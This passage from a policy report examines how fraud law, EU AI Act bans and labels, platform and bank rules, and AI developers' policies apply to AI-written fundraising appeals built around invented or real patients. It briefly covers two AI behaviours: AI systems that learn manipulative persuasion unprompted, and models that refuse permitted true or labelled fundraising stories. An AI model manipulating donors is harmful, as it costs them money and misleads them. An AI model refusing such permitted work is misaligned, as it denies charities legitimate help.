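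Impersonating a business also violates the FTC's *Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses*, which counts nonprofits as businesses. Copied logos and lookalike web addresses are typical violations. The FTC can seek refunds and civil penalties, which Compliance Alliance puts at up to $53,088 per violation.

The rule covers only false claims likely to affect people's choices about goods or services. A donor buys neither, so a defendant could argue that gifts fall outside it, although the FTC plainly meant to protect charities. *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Rule Prohibiting Impersonation Scams*, a law firm's note, explains that the FTC included nonprofits because a company might impersonate one. It adds that the FTC can sue a corporation only if it operates for profit, so mostly the states would have to pursue the charity with the invented girl. A fraudster who makes up both the girl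 and her charity impersonates nobody, so prosecutors would need ordinary fraud law.

In the UK, the Code of Fundraising Practice applies to charities, the companies they hire and online fundraising platforms (Withers' *Fundraising Regulator Publishes A New Code Of Fundraising Practice* (2025)). The Fundraising Regulator investigates complaints and publishes its findings, but it cannot fine anyone. Its *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising* makes charities responsible for whatever their AI tools produce, and says they should tell donors more when the risk of misleading them is greater. If an appeal featured an invented girl whom readers took for a real patient, a general AI policy on the charity's website would hardly be enough disclosure.

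In its guidance, the regulator also asks charities to have a person check AI-generated content for accuracy, fairness and legality before using it. Taken literally, this rules out sending a million individually written letters. For chatbots without immediate human oversight, the regulator asks only for monitoring and audits, even though their replies vary just as much and donors read them before anyone at the charity does. In September 2026, the regulator told companies that sell AI tools to charities that it expects them to reflect the guidance too, according to UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too*. That could help if the tools include a checking step, which a small charity is unlikely to build itself.

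The campaign to save the hospital is not a charity, so most of these rules do not apply to it.

### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI outright. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
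3. These techniques substantially impair people's ability to make an informed decision, or aim to, and lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
4. That decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

National market surveillance authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. Fines can reach €35 million or, for a company, 7% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. Because the fines are so high, the Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly.

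A system can break the ban without anyone intending manipulation if it has learned manipulative techniques by itself. This matters for software that keeps whichever letter raises the most money. The harder condition for a victim appeal to meet is significant harm. If 100,000 people each give €30 to the invented girl, they lose €3 million in total, but hardly any of them will miss the money. The Commission treats the number of people affected as relevant, but says the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A fraud that takes a little from each of many people may therefore fall outside the ban, even though the ban could cover one that takes €2,000 from the owner of a missing dog.

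Harm to other people also counts. A regulator could argue that the €3 million would otherwise have paid for real patients' treatment, but would have to show a plausible causal link between the false appeal and those patients' loss. That would be difficult, because nobody knows where the donors would have given instead.

A second ban, with the same threshold for harm, covers AI that exploits people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Commission gives the example of scams aimed at older people, and accepts that a loss may be significant for them even if it would not be for most people. It excludes loneliness because anybody can be lonely, and grief is presumably excluded for the same reason. A charity that picked a story because the reader had lost a daughter would therefore probably not break this ban, though it could still break the general one.

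The campaign's true stories are probably lawful. The Commission considers emotional appeals acceptable if they are transparent and accurate, and it does not consider personalized advertising manipulative in itself. EU consumer law does not require significant harm, but it protects consumers from unfair business practices, and a request for a donation or a vote does not fit that category well.

### Labels on generated content

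The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2, 2026 (European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026)). Companies that supply image, audio, video or text generators must put machine-readable marks in their output. Generators already on the market had until December 2 to comply, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), so the grace period has only just ended. Pictures already circulating before August do not need marks (Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*).

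Organizations that publish a "deep fake" must also label it visibly. The European Commission (2026) includes realistic depictions of people who could plausibly exist, so the charity has to label its photograph of the invented girl, even if it did not mean to deceive anyone. The generator's hidden mark does not replace the visible label. A cartoon of her would not need a label. A photorealistic picture made by someone using AI privately would not need one either, because the duty applies only to professional use. Breaches can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

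The duty to label text is much weaker. It covers only text published to inform the public about matters of public interest, and it does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Private letters do not count as published, and most advertising copy is outside the rule. So the charity must label the girl's face but can usually leave her name, age and life story unlabelled. The earlier experiments suggest that the story matters more than the photograph, so the law may be stricter about the less important part.

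A fraudster can also avoid the labelling duty by using a stolen photograph of a real child.

China's labelling rules, in force since September 2025, place more responsibility on platforms, which must check uploads for hidden marks and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated, even if the person who posted it did not declare it. These checks could affect even a fraudster who ignores every other duty, but they depend on detectors that miss many generated pictures. In the EU, very large platforms must reduce the risks their services create for society, and they can choose prominent labels as one way to do so.

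The European duties are too new for anyone to know whether they reduce fraud. Their cost to honest senders is easier to predict, because in experiments charities have often received fewer donations when they disclosed using AI.

### What platforms can check

California's AB 488 is one of the most detailed laws on fundraising platforms. Since June 12, 2024, platforms have had to register with the state's attorney general before asking for donations online (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California AB 488 Charitable Funds Rules in Effect* (2024)), and they must report on their activities every year. The attorney general supervises them as trustees of the money, according to a California Assembly analysis. Platforms that do not file these reports automatically lose their registration until they comply (NonProfit PRO's *California Amends Digital Fundraising Regulation*).

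A platform may collect only for charities in good standing. Adler & Colvin's *California Issues Final Regulations to Charitable Fundraising Platform Law* (2024) explains that this rule excludes charities that have lost their tax exemption or that the attorney general has barred from fundraising. The California Legislature's *AB 488* also requires the platform to keep donations in a separate account and send them promptly to the charity.

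Supporters can often start a crowdfunding campaign for a charity without its written consent if the platform meets certain conditions, according to Venable (2024). The platform sends the money to the real charity, so a fraudster who starts a campaign in the Red Cross's name should never receive any of it. He would gain more from a fake website with his own bank account, or from a personal campaign for a sick girl with no charity behind it. The good-standing check does not prevent either. The charity with the invented girl passes the check because its tax status and clinics are real.

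For personal campaigns, donors depend mostly on the platform's own checks. An identity check confirms who will receive the money but doesn't show whether the patient exists. Paying the hospital directly is a much stronger safeguard, because a hospital has no bill for an invented patient. However, families also need money for rent, travel and funerals, often within days.

A platform could release the first $500 after an identity check and hold the rest until a hospital, landlord or funeral home confirms the need. A real family would have money for its first week, while a fraudster who had raised $6,000 would get only $500 and need a new identity to try again. If no confirmation came, the platform could return the other $5,500 to the donors.

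Refunds work less well, because donors who never discover a fraud will not ask for their money back. GoFundMe does offer refunds for up to a year if a campaign turns out to be false, which gives it a good reason to check campaigns.

Platforms can also make tailored appeals easier to investigate. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, the largest platforms must keep public archives of the advertisements they show, including who paid for them and the main criteria used to choose the audience. A journalist could then compare a campaign's stories side by side, which no single voter can do. The archives do not cover emails or private chats, where tailoring is cheapest.

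### Stopping or returning the payment

Banks can notice that a week-old account is receiving hundreds of small payments from strangers, even if they don't know whether the person in the appeal exists. They can delay suspicious payments, try to recall money and share lists of suspect accounts. Since October 2024, the UK has also required banks to reimburse customers whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer, with the sender's bank and the recipient's bank each paying half.

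Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), written for the UK's payments regulator, the PSR, found that the value of APP scams fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. Banks returned 65% of the money lost, up from 54%. The official reimbursement rate is higher because it covers only claims that banks accept as eligible. The PSR (2026) reports that victims got back 88% of the money in those claims in the first 18 months.

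The evaluation had no comparison group, since the rule applied to every bank at once. Its best evidence that the rule caused the improvement is that the five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most. Part of this difference could be chance, because a bank often does better in the year after an unusually bad one. But banks also told the researchers that the rule had led them to improve their checks. Making the recipient's bank pay seems especially useful against false appeals, because that bank can see the fraudster's account.

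The rule gives the least protection to people who make small gifts. Banks may deduct up to £100 from each claim, so a donor who loses £25 to the invented girl may get nothing back, while a pet owner who loses £1,500 would get at least £1,400. Banks that had not joined an earlier voluntary scheme made a deduction in 93% of cases. A bank that owes nothing on a £25 gift also has less financial reason to stop it. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly in lower-value scams, though the evaluation has no separate figure for charity fraud.

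The rule does not cover payments to foreign accounts or cryptocurrency exchanges. Losses from international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Even if the rule caused that entire increase, it would offset only about half of the £73 million fall. Still, a fraudster abroad has a strong reason to ask for payment into a foreign account. If he uses a British accomplice's account instead, the donor is covered, and the accomplice's bank has a reason to close the account.

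The charity with the invented girl would probably not count as a scam for this purpose, because donors paid the organization they meant to pay and it spent the money on malaria.

Payment delays and recalls depend on catching the fraud quickly. British banks can hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual, but once the money has arrived, a fraudster can move it on within minutes. Report Fraud therefore advises donors to call their bank as soon as possible. A donor who learns about the fraud six months later has little chance of recovering the money this way.

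Shared lists could work well against fraudsters who reuse their contact details, as many of the suspicious accounts on social media did. If one bank or platform reported such details, the others could block them. But a small charity listed by mistake might be unable to open an account anywhere, so it needs a quick way to appeal.

### What AI developers can do

The big AI companies' usage policies forbid fraud, and the companies can close the accounts of customers who break them. But fraud is hard to recognize from a single request. "Write a letter about a nine-year-old girl with malaria" could come from a fraudster, a charity, or an honest fundraiser who will add a note at the top explaining that the girl is a composite. The developer can't see how the finished letter is labeled or whose bank account receives the donations. It is more likely to notice a customer who requests personas for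 forty grieving mothers, with hospital bills and voices, in one night.

A fraudster can also download a model and run it on his own computer, where no company can see the requests. Controls on commercial models therefore work best against people who don't want to spend the time or effort to do this.

Some developers have limited how their models can be used to target voters. A company's terms of service may restrict the hospital campaign more than the law does.

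Developers also test how manipulative their models are. Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published with Gemini 3 Pro. They deliberately measured effects below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, partly because researchers cannot ethically inflict such harm. Other tests check whether a model refuses to persuade people unethically. A low score for manipulative techniques can reassure a regulator about how the model tends to behave, but the Gemini experiments showed that it is a poor guide to how many people the model would persuade.

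Those experiments covered three subjects, none of which was charity. A more relevant test would ask models to invent patients and present them as real, then count how often they complied. It should also count how often they refused to help with true stories or with composite stories labelled as such, since a children's hospital couldn't use a model that refused all sad stories.

### How the three senders fare

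The table shows the likely result of each safeguard, assuming that all three senders reach people where it applies:

| Safeguard | Fraudster abroad | Charity with an invented girl | Campaign with true, tailored stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration and fundraising codes | Ignores them | Regulator can act on a complaint | Mostly exempt |
| EU ban on manipulation | Applies if individual losses are large | Harm probably too small | Probably lawful persuasion |
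| EU picture labels | Ignores them | Must label the photograph | None needed for real photographs |
| California's platform law | Keeps him from money raised for real charities | Passes the check | Does not apply |
| UK reimbursement | Covers UK transfers, minus up to £100 | Probably does not apply | Does not apply |
| AI developers' policies | Forbidden, but hard to detect | Deception forbidden, but hard to detect | Some restrict voter targeting |

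The fraudster breaks nearly every rule, but most can be enforced only if someone can find him. Payment checks are the main exception, because a bank can freeze his account even if an authority in Texas or France never learns his name.

The charity is the easiest of the three to punish but perhaps the hardest to notice. It has an address, trustees and a reputation, so a single complaint from a former nurse could be enough to start an investigation. Without a complaint, little would raise suspicion, because its accounts look normal and its money goes to the clinics. Occasional audits would catch it if regulators required charities to show the consent form for a featured patient. This would take an honest charity very little work, since it should already have the form.

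The campaign might not break any rule in the table. In the EU, however, a regulation on political advertising has limited this kind of tailoring since October 2025. Online political advertisers must get a person's explicit consent to use their data for targeting, and they cannot profile people by sensitive traits such as religion. The regulation limits which data the campaign can use to match patients with voters, but not how moving the stories can be.

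### Costs to small charities, urgent appeals and free speech

Registration is most burdensome for small charities, relative to their size. A donate button on a website counts as asking for donations in most states that require registration, according to Wiss' *Charitable Solicitation Registration* (2026), although the First Amendment Encyclopedia describes the legal status of online appeals as less clear. If each state's form took three hours, 40 of them would take three working weeks, whether the charity raised $20,000 or $20 million. Philanthropy Roundtable's *The 50-State Index of Charity Regulations* (2023) found that states with heavier regulation have relatively fewer charities. This correlation, reported by a group that argues against overregulation, does not show that the rules drove charities away. A single registration valid in every state would reduce the burden without making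 it easier for fraudsters to hide.

Frontier Economics estimates that the payment rule also costs British banks an extra £44 million to £56 million a year in prevention and paperwork, which is less than the £73 million fall in scams. It found some extra friction for customers, mostly on riskier payments, but little evidence of wider harm.

Delays do the most harm to urgent appeals. After an earthquake, a new local group may have no registration or history, and its bank account may look exactly like a fraudster's. Blocking the account could lead to deaths, but letting every new group through would help people who set up fake ones just after the disaster. Established charities could receive donations for groups they know and pass the money on. This would favor well-connected groups, but it is faster than having a bank vet a group it doesn't know.

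US courts treat asking for donations as protected speech, which limits how lawmakers can regulate it. In 1988, in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind*, the Supreme Court struck down a requirement that professional fundraisers tell people, before asking for money, what share of past donations had reached the charities. A law requiring every charity to disclose that AI had helped with its letter could face the same objection, particularly if this reduced donations to honest causes. In 2003, however, the Court allowed Illinois to sue fundraisers for lying about how much of the money went to charity. A ban on presenting an invented girl as a real patient to raise money is therefore easier to defend in court than a general duty to disclose AI.

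Under the same distinction, the hospital campaign would remain mostly unrestricted. Its stories are true and its subject is political, so it has the strongest claim to protection. Lawmakers could still require it to publish every version it sends, which would expose any misleading selection of patients. Limiting how emotional the stories may be would be much more dangerous, because officials, including some who may have ordered the hospital's closure, would have to decide which true stories about it are too moving for voters to read.
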